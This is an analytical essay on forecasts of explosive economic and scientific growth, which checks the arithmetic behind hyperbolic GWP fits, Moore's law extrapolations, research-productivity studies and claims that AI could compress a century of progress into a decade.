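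The equation divides 179 billion by the number of years left until its final date, raised to the power 0.99. At the start of 1960, with 66.87 years left, it gives a population of 2.8 billion. The real population was about 3.0 billion, so the equation was about 7 percent too low, which was also its typical error on the older data. At the start of 2020, with 6.87 years left, it gives 26.6 billion, but the real population was about 7.8 billion. A year before the final date it gives 179 billion, while the real population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion.

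For decades the equation seemed to be working. *Science* printed follow-ups titled "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987, both on a list kept by Stuart Umpleby. Around 1994, halfway between the paper and the doomsday it predicted, the equation gave a population of 5.6 billion. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the real population was still higher.

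The growth rate fell below the curve long before the population did. On this hyperbola, the yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left before the curve reaches infinity, so it should have been 1.7 percent in 1968 and 3 percent in 1994. Real growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and had fallen to about 1.5 percent by 1994. A comparison of growth rates would have shown the break about twenty years earlier than a comparison of population totals, because the fast growth of the 1960s had put the population ahead of the curve and the slowdown took decades to use up that lead.

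The cause was the demographic transition, the change from large families to small ones as countries grow richer. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. One leading explanation is that advancing technology raised the value of education, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. The transition removed half of Kremer's loop. More people could still produce more ideas, but the extra output now raised incomes instead of increasing the population.

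A hyperbola is also easy to adjust after such a failure. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an adjustable version of the equation, suggests moving doomsday to about 2100 and raising the exponent to 1.17, which again gives a reasonably good fit. Since an analyst can keep moving the date at which the curve reaches infinity, a good fit is weak evidence for the curve.

### Roodman's forecast for 2047

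Population growth is no longer accelerating, but GWP can still grow through higher output per person, so Roodman fitted his curve to GWP. In his model, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy plus a random shock at every moment, and the effects of each shock carry forward. A plague, for example, lowers the base from which the following century grows. He simulated thousands of alternative histories from the same starting point. In one of the twenty he plotted, output goes to infinity by 3000 BC, and in some others it has not done so by AD 5000.

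His preferred estimate of b is 0.55, so an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast. Half of the futures simulated from 2019 GWP reach infinity by 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The chance that a simulated economy never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69. These figures are conditional on the model being right, so they are not the odds that the real economy will explode.

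Some changes to the data barely move Roodman's median year. It moved to 2050 when he lowered all the older figures in line with their uncertainty, and to 2043 when he raised them. Including estimates back to a million BC and annual figures since 1950 gave 2060. But fitting the model to population alone gave 2175, because the population record includes the fall in fertility.

The end date of the data matters more. When Roodman ended his series in 2000, to compare it with an older one, the median date for the explosion was 2031. Extending the data to 2019 moved it to 2047. Hanson's best hyperbola, fitted to data from before 2000, went to infinity in 2004.

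Roodman also tested whether history had followed his curve by fitting the model only to data before a given date, simulating what should come next, and checking where the real figure fell among the simulations. GWP in 1820 was higher than 95 percent of the simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. All four figures since 1990 were low. Growth was therefore faster than the model predicted during the Industrial Revolution and has been slower recently. He took this as strong evidence that the nineteenth century broke with the past. By contrast, AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) plotted doubling times against GWP and found the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on trend, but it called its own analysis very crude and took no position.

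The smooth hyperbola in Roodman's graph passes through about $79 trillion in 2019, close to the actual $74 trillion. But by then the curve was growing by 6.4 percent a year, while the actual economy had averaged 3.7 percent since 2000. Population showed the same warning sign in 1994, when it was roughly at the curve's level but growing about half as fast as the curve required. The gap in levels is now widening too. If GWP has grown by 3 percent a year since 2019, it is about $90 trillion in 2026, while the curve has reached about $130 trillion.

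If the curve restarts from the real growth rate of 3.7 percent in 2019, with b still at 0.55, the formula for the time to infinity gives 49 years, or about 2068. Even that date assumes growth begins to accelerate again immediately.

Roodman did not believe in infinite output either, because new ideas take time to spread and the Earth receives a limited flow of usable energy. In one of his simulations, output shoots up, then collapses to almost nothing because growth uses up natural resources faster than they recover. He concluded that the long-run record points to instability, which could mean a great acceleration or a disaster. He considered AI the most plausible route to an acceleration.

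### Whether AI could repair the broken link

AI matters to this argument because it might reconnect output to the number of workers. People stopped having more children as their incomes rose, but companies can spend extra income on more computers. If those computers do the work of people, including research, Kremer's feedback loop resumes. More output pays for more AI workers, who have more ideas, which raise output further. Tom Davidson made this case in Coefficient Giving's 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, which found that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once machines can substitute very well for labour.

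Roodman gives an example of how strong the loop can be. An economy begins with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all of them. Doubling the workers, factories and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds 4 units to each input instead of 1. Each input triples from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36.

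If the number of workers is fixed, and machines account for a third of production and labour for the rest, doubling the machines raises output by only 26 percent. Each further doubling takes twice as many new machines as the last and still adds only 26 percent, so growth slows unless technology improves enough to compensate. AI workers would remove this limit because their number could grow along with the machines.

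Davidson also offered an argument for people who distrust all such models. Growth has become much faster over history, and nobody understands exactly why, so he argued that it would be a mistake to rule out another large acceleration. This is a reason to take explosive growth seriously, but it can't establish when that growth would come or whether AI would cause it.

*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, objects that the explosive results depend on a "knife edge". If doubling all the inputs that people can accumulate slightly more than doubles output, output accelerates toward infinity, but if it slightly less than doubles output, diminishing returns eventually slow growth.

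The margin for explosive growth depends on technology. Suppose land and other natural resources are fixed and account for a tenth of production. Doubling everything else then raises output by 87 percent, so technology has to improve by about 7 percent for output to double. Roodman's calculations from American data for 1930 to 2015 imply that technology improved by roughly 19 percent for every doubling of research spending, even though ideas were becoming harder to find. By that estimate, the economy would be well inside the explosive range. Steady exponential growth is itself a special case, because it requires b to be exactly zero unless something outside the model holds the growth rate constant.

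The weak point in this defence is the assumption that a fixed input's share of production stays at a tenth however scarce the input becomes. If a factory needs a metal that nothing can replace, the supply of that metal will limit output even with a thousand times as many AI workers. Whether growth becomes explosive then depends on how well abundant inputs can replace scarce ones, which cannot be determined from the long-run record of GWP.

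Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed both sides in 2023. They found three main reasons to expect explosive growth, about ten times as fast as today's: AI workers would restore increasing returns, their number could rise very quickly, and automating many tasks in a short time would give output a large temporary boost. They weighed these against nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what its owners want, and considered most of the objections unlikely to be decisive. They thought explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence in it was unjustified.

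### How much the ancient data can support

Davidson's mechanism could work even if past economic growth was never hyperbolic. But the claim that AI would continue an old acceleration depends on historical evidence, and in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) doubted that this evidence was good enough. He examined the claim that, until the twentieth century, the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the economy.

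Garfinkel objects that a hyperbolic curve can seem to fit even if growth accelerated only once. Imagine an economy that grows by 0.1 percent a year until 1800 and by 3 percent a year afterwards. Growth never accelerates within either period. But the economy is larger in the later period, so a regression of the growth rate on size will give a positive b, and an analyst could extend the curve to infinity. He argues that Kremer's main regressions showed only that population growth had increased, which everybody already knew. Distinguishing a hyperbola from a single step requires knowing whether growth was already speeding up in the thousands of years before industry.

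The figures for that period are largely guesses. The most widely used population estimates come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Later authors copied or adjusted earlier figures, so agreement between estimates is weak evidence that they are right. One group of researchers put the margin of error at 75 percent for AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC. Roodman had to fill in income per person before 1500 by assuming that it rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income falling slightly in the century of the Black Death, when historians think average incomes in Europe rose.

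Hanson's foraging mode has an even weaker basis. He used a published estimate of half a million people for 750,000 BC. Roodman checked the calculation behind it and found that the stated area and population density multiply to 9.65 million. The scientist who had published the estimate agreed that there was probably a mistake. If 9.65 million were right, there would have been more than twice as many people in 750,000 BC as in 10,000 BC, and there would be no foraging mode with a constant doubling time. The larger number may be just as wrong. Hanson later acknowledged in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the data for foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor".

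Garfinkel thought the most likely alternative to a hyperbola was that growth in each earlier era was irregular, below some rough upper limit. He also cited radiocarbon studies suggesting that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions instead of one smooth global change. Roodman accepted that accelerations may come in episodes, but thought Garfinkel's test used the wrong threshold. A growth rate exactly proportional to size means b = 1, but any b above zero is enough for an explosion, and Roodman's estimate was 0.55. He also defended Kremer, who had checked whether the errors in his regressions were independent, as they should be in a good model.

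Roodman is right that rejecting b = 1 doesn't rule out most hyperbolas. But a single step in the growth rate also produces a b above zero, so his reply doesn't resolve the problem with the fit. His own test makes the problem worse, because three successive figures from the industrial period lie above the curve and the most recent ones lie below it, roughly the pattern a step would produce.

### AI as the next stretch of the curve

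Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has defended applying the hyperbolic reading to AI, which he described as "just another, faster step in the hyperbolic growth we are currently experiencing", without a sudden change even in the growth rate. He expects weaker AI to raise annual growth to something like 50 percent, years before AI is powerful enough to double the economy in a year. His test of this view is whether world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one.

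Roodman's smooth curve passes the test. With b at 0.55, each doubling takes about 32 percent of the time left before the curve reaches infinity. A four-year doubling therefore begins about 12.6 years before that point and ends about 8.6 years before it, while the first one-year doubling begins about 3 years before it. On such a curve, people would have more than five years of visibly extraordinary growth as a warning.

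Christiano's argument does not depend on perfect data from antiquity. In a discussion of Garfinkel's essay, he provisionally agreed that the figures are too poor to show whether growth was accelerating much before the Industrial Revolution. He also described how a faster growth mode could take over gradually. If an automated sector doubles every year or two, by the time it makes up a tenth of the economy it adds about 5 percentage points to yearly growth, and a year or two later it adds about 10. Depending on how closely one looks, this is either a new growth mode in Hanson's sense or a smooth acceleration of the whole economy's growth.

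World economic growth has not accelerated since the 1960s, and gross world product is already falling behind the hyperbola that fits the longer record. An AI-driven acceleration would depart from the trend of the past sixty years and return growth to the older hyperbolic trend, if that trend was real.

Suppose that GWP keeps growing by 3 percent a year and reaches about $137 trillion in 2040, and that AI then multiplies it almost sevenfold overnight. This jump equals about 65 years of growth on the recent exponential trend, but it only brings output back to Roodman's hyperbola, which stands at about $940 trillion in 2040. An analyst who thinks in Hanson's modes would instead ask whether output then kept doubling at a new, constant rate.

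## Using past rates from physics and computing

Gross world product combines every kind of progress, and its older figures are partly guesswork, so a single field with better records can seem like a safer guide. Forecasters often choose computing because engineers have measured chips closely for more than half a century. Others choose physics because "a century of science" tends to make people think of relativity and quantum mechanics.

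Anyone who borrows a rate from a field assumes that it will continue, and also that the quantity it describes can stand in for the one the forecast is about. The second assumption is easier to overlook. Suppose that computing power C doubles every D years, and that a forecaster wants to know about some result Q, such as the accuracy of weather forecasts. If the two follow the formula

Q = C^e

then Q doubles every D/e years. With D at 2 and e at 0.1, that is once every 20 years. If each doubling of C instead adds the same fixed amount to Q, then Q rises in a straight line and its doubling time keeps getting longer. The chips improve equally fast in both cases.

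### Moore's law and 20,000 years of progress

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique of the intelligence explosion, Thorstad writes that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. That is about a 33-million-fold increase, or 25 doublings in 50 years.

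In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001) sees Moore's law as one stretch of a much longer trend. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Older technologies such as relays and vacuum tubes had driven progress before the integrated circuit, so he calls Moore's law the fifth "paradigm" of computing. He argues that whenever one method reaches its limits, another takes over. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 but computing power to keep growing.

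By Kurzweil's figures, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He calls this "double" exponential growth, because the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Unlike a hyperbola, such a curve does not reach infinity at a finite date. He accepts that his "Singularity" would look like a break only to people with today's limitations, and would not be a mathematical one.

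Kurzweil also claims that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, which leads to his best-known forecast, that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He gets this figure if each whole decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade, at twice the starting rate, then adds 20 years of progress, the second adds 40, and the tenth, at 1,024 times the starting rate, adds 10,240, for a total of 20,460. The same method gives his other forecast, of a hundred years of progress in the century's first 25 years (20 + 40 + half of 80). If the rate rises smoothly instead, the century's total falls to about 14,800 years, a difference that would matter little to his argument.

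The ten-year doubling matters far more, and the computing record doesn't show it. If the doubling time fell from three years to one over roughly seventy years, the growth rate of computing tripled in that time, which means it doubled only about every 45 years. Kurzweil gets his ten years from the intervals between "paradigm shifts" in technology, which he says took a century or two around AD 1000 and only a few years by 2001. But deciding what counts as a paradigm shift is a matter of judgment, and recent ones come to mind more easily than medieval ones.

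*How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that it is unclear what Kurzweil means by "progress", and that his number must be wildly wrong on any reading that involves human knowledge or well-being. His figures for the past support this criticism. He equates the whole twentieth century with 25 years of progress at the 2001 rate, which implies that the rate doubled every 18 years or slightly less, on average. On that curve, the 1990s produced roughly seven times as much progress as the 1940s, the decade of nuclear weapons, mass-produced penicillin and the transistor, which few historians of technology would accept.

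By Kurzweil's reckoning, the first 25 years of his forecast, now over, should have brought four times the progress of the entire twentieth century. World economic growth has not sped up in that time. He could answer that output is the wrong measure of progress, but then no one can check his forecast without another measure.

### Moravec's forecast for 2010

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a forecast that is much easier to check. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated that a computer would need about 10 trillion operations per second to match a human brain. He then extended the long-term trend in the price of computing and concluded that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010.

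In 2008 Roadrunner, a supercomputer that IBM built for roughly $100 million, passed 1,000 trillion operations per second. At that price, $10 million bought about 100 trillion operations per second, ten times Moravec's original estimate of what matching the brain would require. He had by then raised his estimate to the same 100 trillion, so his date for the hardware was almost exactly right. But no computer of 2010 had anything like human intelligence.

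Moravec projected computing power correctly for more than twenty years, then used it to predict machine intelligence. That prediction also depended on how well programmers could turn operations into intelligent behaviour, and nobody had a record of that trend.

People still make the same inference. *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports a talk by the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, who used the number of adjustable parameters in a language model as a stand-in for its intelligence. He said this number was growing about tenfold each year and predicted that the models would surpass human intelligence within five years. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, who spoke next in a personal capacity, objected that the essence of physics is asking good questions, and he thought people were still unchallenged at that. Both men thought AI might learn to do it within a decade. Five years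 of tenfold growth would make a model 100,000 times larger, but that alone doesn't show how much better its physics would be, though Schwartz's prediction may still be right.

Thorstad supports this point with transistor counts. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent since 1972, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He also cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear gains in performance.

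The chess result, however, depends on the Elo scale used to measure playing strength. A lead of 400 Elo points means the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. With a lead of 800, the ratio is a hundred to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply measures that show exponential gains, and these odds are one such measure. They still don't help his opponents much, because nobody has shown that tenfold better odds at chess make a system ten times better at designing AI.

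### A survey of Nobel Prize discoveries

Physics has no measure of progress comparable to computing's transistor count. The number of papers is a poor substitute because it mostly reflects how many people write them. New Things Under the Sun's *Science is getting harder*, a review of research on scientific progress, reports that the numbers of papers and authors grew at nearly the same rate during the twentieth century, staying at about two papers per author.

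In 2018 Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen randomly paired Nobel-winning discoveries and asked leading scientists which of the two was more significant, according to the online magazine UnHerd. A physicist might have to choose between the Compton effect, which won a prize in 1927, and giant magnetoresistance, which won one in 2007. Collison and Nielsen then estimated, for each decade, how often a discovery made in it would be judged more significant than one made in another decade.

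Physicists favoured the discoveries of the 1910s to the 1930s, when quantum mechanics was developed, over later work. In chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the second half of the twentieth century were rated higher than those from the first, with no clear trend after 1950. ArtsJournal's *We're Spending More On Scientific Research* summarises the overall finding as a nearly constant rate of important breakthroughs despite a vastly larger investment of money and time.

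The physics results stop at the end of the 1980s. Collison and Nielsen explain, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), that only three discoveries made since 1990 had won the physics prize by then, too few for a reliable estimate. They considered this shortage a bad sign. Across the three science prizes, about 90 percent of prize-winning papers before the 1970s were less than twenty years old at the time of the award, compared with closer to 50 percent by 2015.

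But a backlog would produce the same delay. If a committee can honour one discovery a year while physicists make one and a half that deserve it, twenty discoveries will be waiting after forty years, and a new one will have to wait twenty years for its turn, even though physics has not slowed down. New Things Under the Sun doubts that the committees work through a queue, because they still reward recent work when they think it important enough. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier, for example, received the chemistry prize in 2020 for gene-editing work less than ten years old. A backlog may still explain part of the delay.

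*Is science stagnant, a rant*, a hostile blog post from The Wolf Report, criticizes the survey's sample. Collison and Nielsen approached about 1,000 physicists, and 93 replied. Each received 20 pairs of discoveries, 1,860 in total, and the physicists judged 1,370, skipping pairs that included a discovery they didn't know. Hardly any pair came up twice, so nobody can check whether two physicists would agree about it. That matters less because the survey compares decades rather than single discoveries. Each decade appeared in roughly 300 comparisons, enough to keep the random error to about three percentage points if the answers were independent.

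A larger sample would not remove the effect of hindsight. By 2018, a discovery from 1925 had had 93 years to become the foundation of other work, while one from 1985 had had 33. Physicists also learn their subject from textbooks that begin with the older results.

The prizes also sample only the very top of the field. If physicists made ten times as many good discoveries in the 1980s as in the 1930s, the survey would show this only through the quality of the few winners, but it should still show it. Suppose one decade yields 100 discoveries and another yields 1,000 of the same average quality and spread. The best of the 1,000 then has a 10 in 11 chance of beating the best of the 100, because there are more candidates. A flat ranking while the number of scientists rose steeply is therefore evidence that the typical discovery became smaller, or that large ones became rarer.

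Even if every answer was sound, the survey produced only a ranking. Two decades with equal scores might have added the same amount to physics or increased existing knowledge by the same proportion, because the questionnaire did not specify which "more significant" meant. Someone who promises a century of physics in a decade can point to a particular century and its discoveries, but cannot take a percentage from this survey and multiply it by ten.

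### Constant per year, falling per researcher

For computing, at least, economists have measured how much work each step of progress takes. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

Research productivity is progress per unit of research effort. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling at a steady rate, so each researcher's contribution to the growth rate must have fallen about 18-fold.

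Thorstad gives the dates as 1971 to 2014, which allows a rough calculation. At one doubling every two years, there were 21.5 doublings in those 43 years, so each took about 14 percent more researchers than the one before. If the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how advanced chips already are, a research workforce that stayed at its 1971 size would have managed only about 10 doublings by 2014, and each would by then have taken almost eight years.

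| Measure, with a doubling every two years | 1971 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers (1971 = 1) | 1 | 18 |
| Doublings of density per decade | 5 | 5 |
| Doublings per decade for each 1971-sized workforce | 5 | 0.28 |
| Transistors added to a chip per researcher (1971 = 1) | 1 | about 165,000 |

The last row comes from Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, which objects to an earlier version of the economists' work. *Must-Read* calls exponential growth an odd standard. Going from 32 million to 64 million times the 1970 density is a vastly larger step than the first doubling, so it should be no surprise that it takes many more people. If output is counted in transistors, researchers have become far more productive.

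All four rows describe the same history. Proportional growth is the natural standard for Bloom and colleagues because they want to explain economic growth, which economists state in percent. It is also the right standard for asking whether Moore's law can continue, since the law describes doublings. But "ideas are getting harder to find" does not mean that engineers now achieve less in absolute terms than their predecessors did.

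Research productivity has also fallen in fields other than chips. Thorstad cites a study in which the number of drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while the growth of crop yields dropped by 15 percent. By this measure, the productivity of agricultural research almost halved.

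### Can AI outrun the difficulty?

François Chollet, an AI researcher, made a similar argument before the economists published their figures. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he claims that science advances linearly even though its resources grow exponentially, because each discovery is harder to make than the last. "We didn't 'get' physics 50 times better in 1990 compared to 1940", he writes.

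Chollet supports this with a simulation. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and each requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, all able to put in the same total effort, and each takes whichever remaining discoveries offer the most impact. On average the first researcher collects 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. These numbers fall by 61 percent and then by 21 percent, whereas an exponential decline, which is what Chollet calls this, would fall by the same percentage each time. The simulation does show that the first researchers take the best discoveries when the stock is fixed. Chollet admits that the stock grows when someone opens up a new field. He assumes that new fields also become harder to find, and says he has no data.

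Chollet's model of a self-improving AI depends on the same idea. Each discovery makes the AI faster, but is worth less than the last by a constant factor. If that factor is 2, the discoveries are worth 1, then a half, then a quarter, and their total never exceeds 2. The AI's speed levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking, so its progress slows toward zero. This result follows directly from the assumption that there is only a finite amount to learn about intelligence. Chollet allows that the AI could sustain linear progress if its computing resources grew exponentially, and could do better if they grew fast enough.

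Thorstad more generally compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. This "fishing-out" is a feature of the problem, so replacing human researchers with AI does not remove it. He adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

The economics blog Noahpinion replies, much as Davidson did for the whole economy, that companies can add AI researchers by building more data centres. The post also argues that some of the decline came from the researchers themselves, citing a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu. They estimate that average ability in American research fell by 37 to 53 percent as the sector expanded and took in less able people. Human scientists also need longer and longer to learn what their predecessors discovered, while an AI system can absorb that literature quickly.

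Thorstad concedes a "sliver of truth" to the point about learning. The point about ability has limited force too. If the estimate for American research as a whole also held for chips, removing the effect of ability would reduce the 18-fold fall in productivity to between 8-fold and 11-fold. Most of the decline would remain, and AI researchers would have to overcome it by being more numerous or working faster.

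Moore's law shows that growing effort can offset growing difficulty, as it did for over forty years. If each doubling in Yudkowsky's series of self-designing computers took 14 percent more work than the last, as it did for chips, doubling times would still shrink, from 12 months to about 7 and then to about 4. At that rate, fishing-out alone would not prevent an acceleration.

But those numbers are based on the assumption that the computers do all the work of improving chips, and that faster thinking speeds up all of it. Thorstad points out that better hardware also requires mines, factories and large amounts of energy, any of which could become a bottleneck. Noahpinion also grants that some essential task may still need human researchers, and that AI may eventually run into diminishing returns.

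The effect of a one-off increase in researchers also fades. If the number of chip researchers had risen tenfold in 2014 and then stayed constant, the same 14 percent rule implies about 17 doublings in 13 years instead of 34 years. After that, progress would be back at its old pace and still slowing. Thorstad is arguing against the claim that AI will surpass people by orders of magnitude, and he says that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His argument is therefore weaker against a decade of very fast progress than against an unlimited explosion.

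### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

Michael Park and two colleagues looked for a decline in science as a whole, using citations in place of anyone's opinion. In a paper in *Nature* in 2023 they scored how far each publication displaced the work before it. Physics World's *progress could be slowing down in science and technology finds study* explains the idea. If a paper makes earlier research obsolete, later authors cite the paper without citing its sources. If it only consolidates earlier research, they cite both. The formula is

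score = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references. The score runs from −1 to +1. Average scores fell in every field, and those of the physical sciences fell the most, from 0.36 in 1945 to about 0.

Researchers disagree about whether science changed or only how citations are made and recorded. Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that missing data had produced much of the decline. When a database contains no references for a paper, b and c are both zero, so a single later citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Such gaps are more common in old records. In an extreme case, if 36 percent of the papers from 1945 had no recorded references and all the others scored 0, the average would be 0.36. Park's group replied that the decline persists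 after they account for these papers.

Longer reference lists cause a second problem. A paper with six later papers in group a, two in b and two in c scores 0.4. If two of the six papers in group a had also cited one of the original paper's older sources, the score would have been 0, although the discovery is the same. New Things Under the Sun reports that papers now cite far more work than they used to, and that most of the additional citations go to older papers.

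Patents offer a partial check, since inventors have less reason than academics to cite papers to please senior colleagues. Among American patents that cite any research, the average number of recent papers cited fell from about four around 2000 to fewer than 3.5 by 2015. The variety of topics in paper titles, measured in samples of equal size, also fell slightly, after rising for most of the twentieth century and then levelling off. Both measures have other weaknesses, but missing references in old databases cannot explain either decline.

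Even a real fall in the average score would not show that science as a whole had slowed. If a field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000 and the number of disruptive papers stays at 100 a year, the average drops sharply. Like research productivity, the average score measures output per unit of effort.

### When to carry a rate forward

A forecaster should first check that the past rate is for the same quantity as the forecast. The transistor record supports forecasts about transistors, but using it to forecast intelligence or scientific discovery requires a second record, showing how much each doubling has contributed to them. Moravec had no such record, and anyone who extrapolates from the size of language models also needs one.

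Past yearly rates also depended on growing research effort. Extending Moore's law at its old pace assumes that the research effort behind it will keep doubling about every ten years, as it did between 1971 and 2014. If AI is to supply that effort, the old rate doesn't account for the change in the workforce. The forecaster should instead use productivity per researcher, assume that it falls as the field advances, and state how quickly the number and speed of the AI researchers will grow.

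Twenty-five past doublings are decent evidence that two or three more will follow, but much weaker evidence for another twenty-five, especially when engineers can already name the physical limits. Kurzweil replies that a new technology will take over, as happened with earlier kinds of computer. His forecast depends on inventions nobody has made yet, so it deserves less confidence than a projection for a technology that already exists.

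If a field has only rankings, as physics does, forecasters have no past rate to extrapolate. They can still name particular problems, say how long comparable ones took to solve, and predict when AI will solve the ones they named.

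## Estimating how many years of research AI could compress

Some forecasters measure AI's effect on research by how many years the same progress would take without it. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argued that AI would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Both forecasts imply that progress would be roughly ten times faster. Amodei bases his on how biologists make discoveries, while MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate theirs from the growth of research effort.

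### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin only when "powerful AI" exists. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can carry out tasks lasting weeks largely on its own, and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In 2024 he thought it might arrive as early as 2026.

According to Amodei, biologists make roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR, and these discoveries arguably account for more than half of the field's progress. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and many grew out of small side projects or came later than they could have. For example, scientists knew of CRISPR in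 bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool.

That delay is weaker evidence than it looks, because biologists spent part of those 25 years running experiments to find out what CRISPR does in bacteria. More intelligence would not necessarily have saved all of that time.

Amodei's forecast also depends on how much of biology's progress comes from major discoveries. If they account for half of it and arrive ten times as often, while the rest continues at its old rate, biology speeds up 5.5 times (half of 10 plus half of 1). Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, near the bottom of his range. He reaches the top of the range by assuming that most other progress follows from the major discoveries.

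He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, but open to 1,000 years fitting into 5 to 10, even though the average rate would be the same if it took ten. Experiments and new equipment take a certain amount of time, and researchers need several rounds of them. A delay of a year or two would rule out 100 years of progress in one year, but not necessarily 1,000 in ten.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best people throughout this period. Amodei expects AI to keep improving itself, but thinks each gain in intelligence will help less than the last.

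He also lists what the compressed century would achieve, including eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan to 150 years. Cancer death rates, he notes, have been falling by about 2 percent a year. A hundred years at that rate would cut them by 87 percent, and the 95 percent reduction he considers possible would take about 148 years. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. Another gain of 35 years would bring it to 110, while another gain of the same proportion would bring it to 141. The estimate of a century's progress, even in a single statistic, therefore depends on whether one projects the same absolute gain or the same proportional gain.

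### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse start with human research effort, which grows by about 4 percent a year. They then estimate the growth of AI research effort, measured as the number of human researchers who could make the same contribution.

Each year, developers use about 4.5 times as much computing power to train their largest models, while better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance about threefold. Together, these increase the effective computing power used for training more than tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that developers could use this whole gain to run equally able models with less computing power per copy. They cite the price of running a model with a given score on a general-knowledge test, which fell about 500-fold in under three years. The computing power available for running models also grows about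 2.5-fold a year. On their assumption, the number of AI researchers would therefore grow about 25-fold a year (10 × 2.5).

They say AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human research effort, because it grows 2,400 percent a year and human effort grows 4 percent. The ratio is only about 80 when measured by doubling time, because AI effort doubles every 2.6 months and human effort every 17.7 years.

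Even the 25-fold estimate may be too high. A footnote in the paper implies that halving the cost of running a model takes four times as much effective training. A tenfold increase in effective training would then make models only about 3.2 times cheaper to run, and AI effort would grow about eightfold a year. The recorded fall in prices, however, supports the 25-fold estimate.

Such growth has little effect while AI does only a tiny part of research. The effect becomes large around parity, when AI contributes as much as all human researchers together. If human effort stays at 1 and AI effort grows 25-fold a year, AI effort is 0.04 a year before parity, 1 at parity and 25 a year later, so total effort goes from 1.04 to 2 and then to 26. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with 100,000 AI researchers at human expert level, compared with about ten million human researchers. At that growth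 rate, AI would catch up in about 17 months. They think parity is likely within two decades and could come much sooner, and their accelerated decade begins soon after it.

More researchers don't bring proportionally more progress, though. They duplicate one another's work, and the remaining problems get harder, which is why research productivity has fallen in so many fields. An equation from growth economics allows for both effects:

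g = a × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

where g is the yearly growth rate of technology, S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached and a is a constant. Doubling the effort makes progress only 68 percent faster. Doubling the level of technology cuts the rate of progress to about a fifth unless effort rises too.

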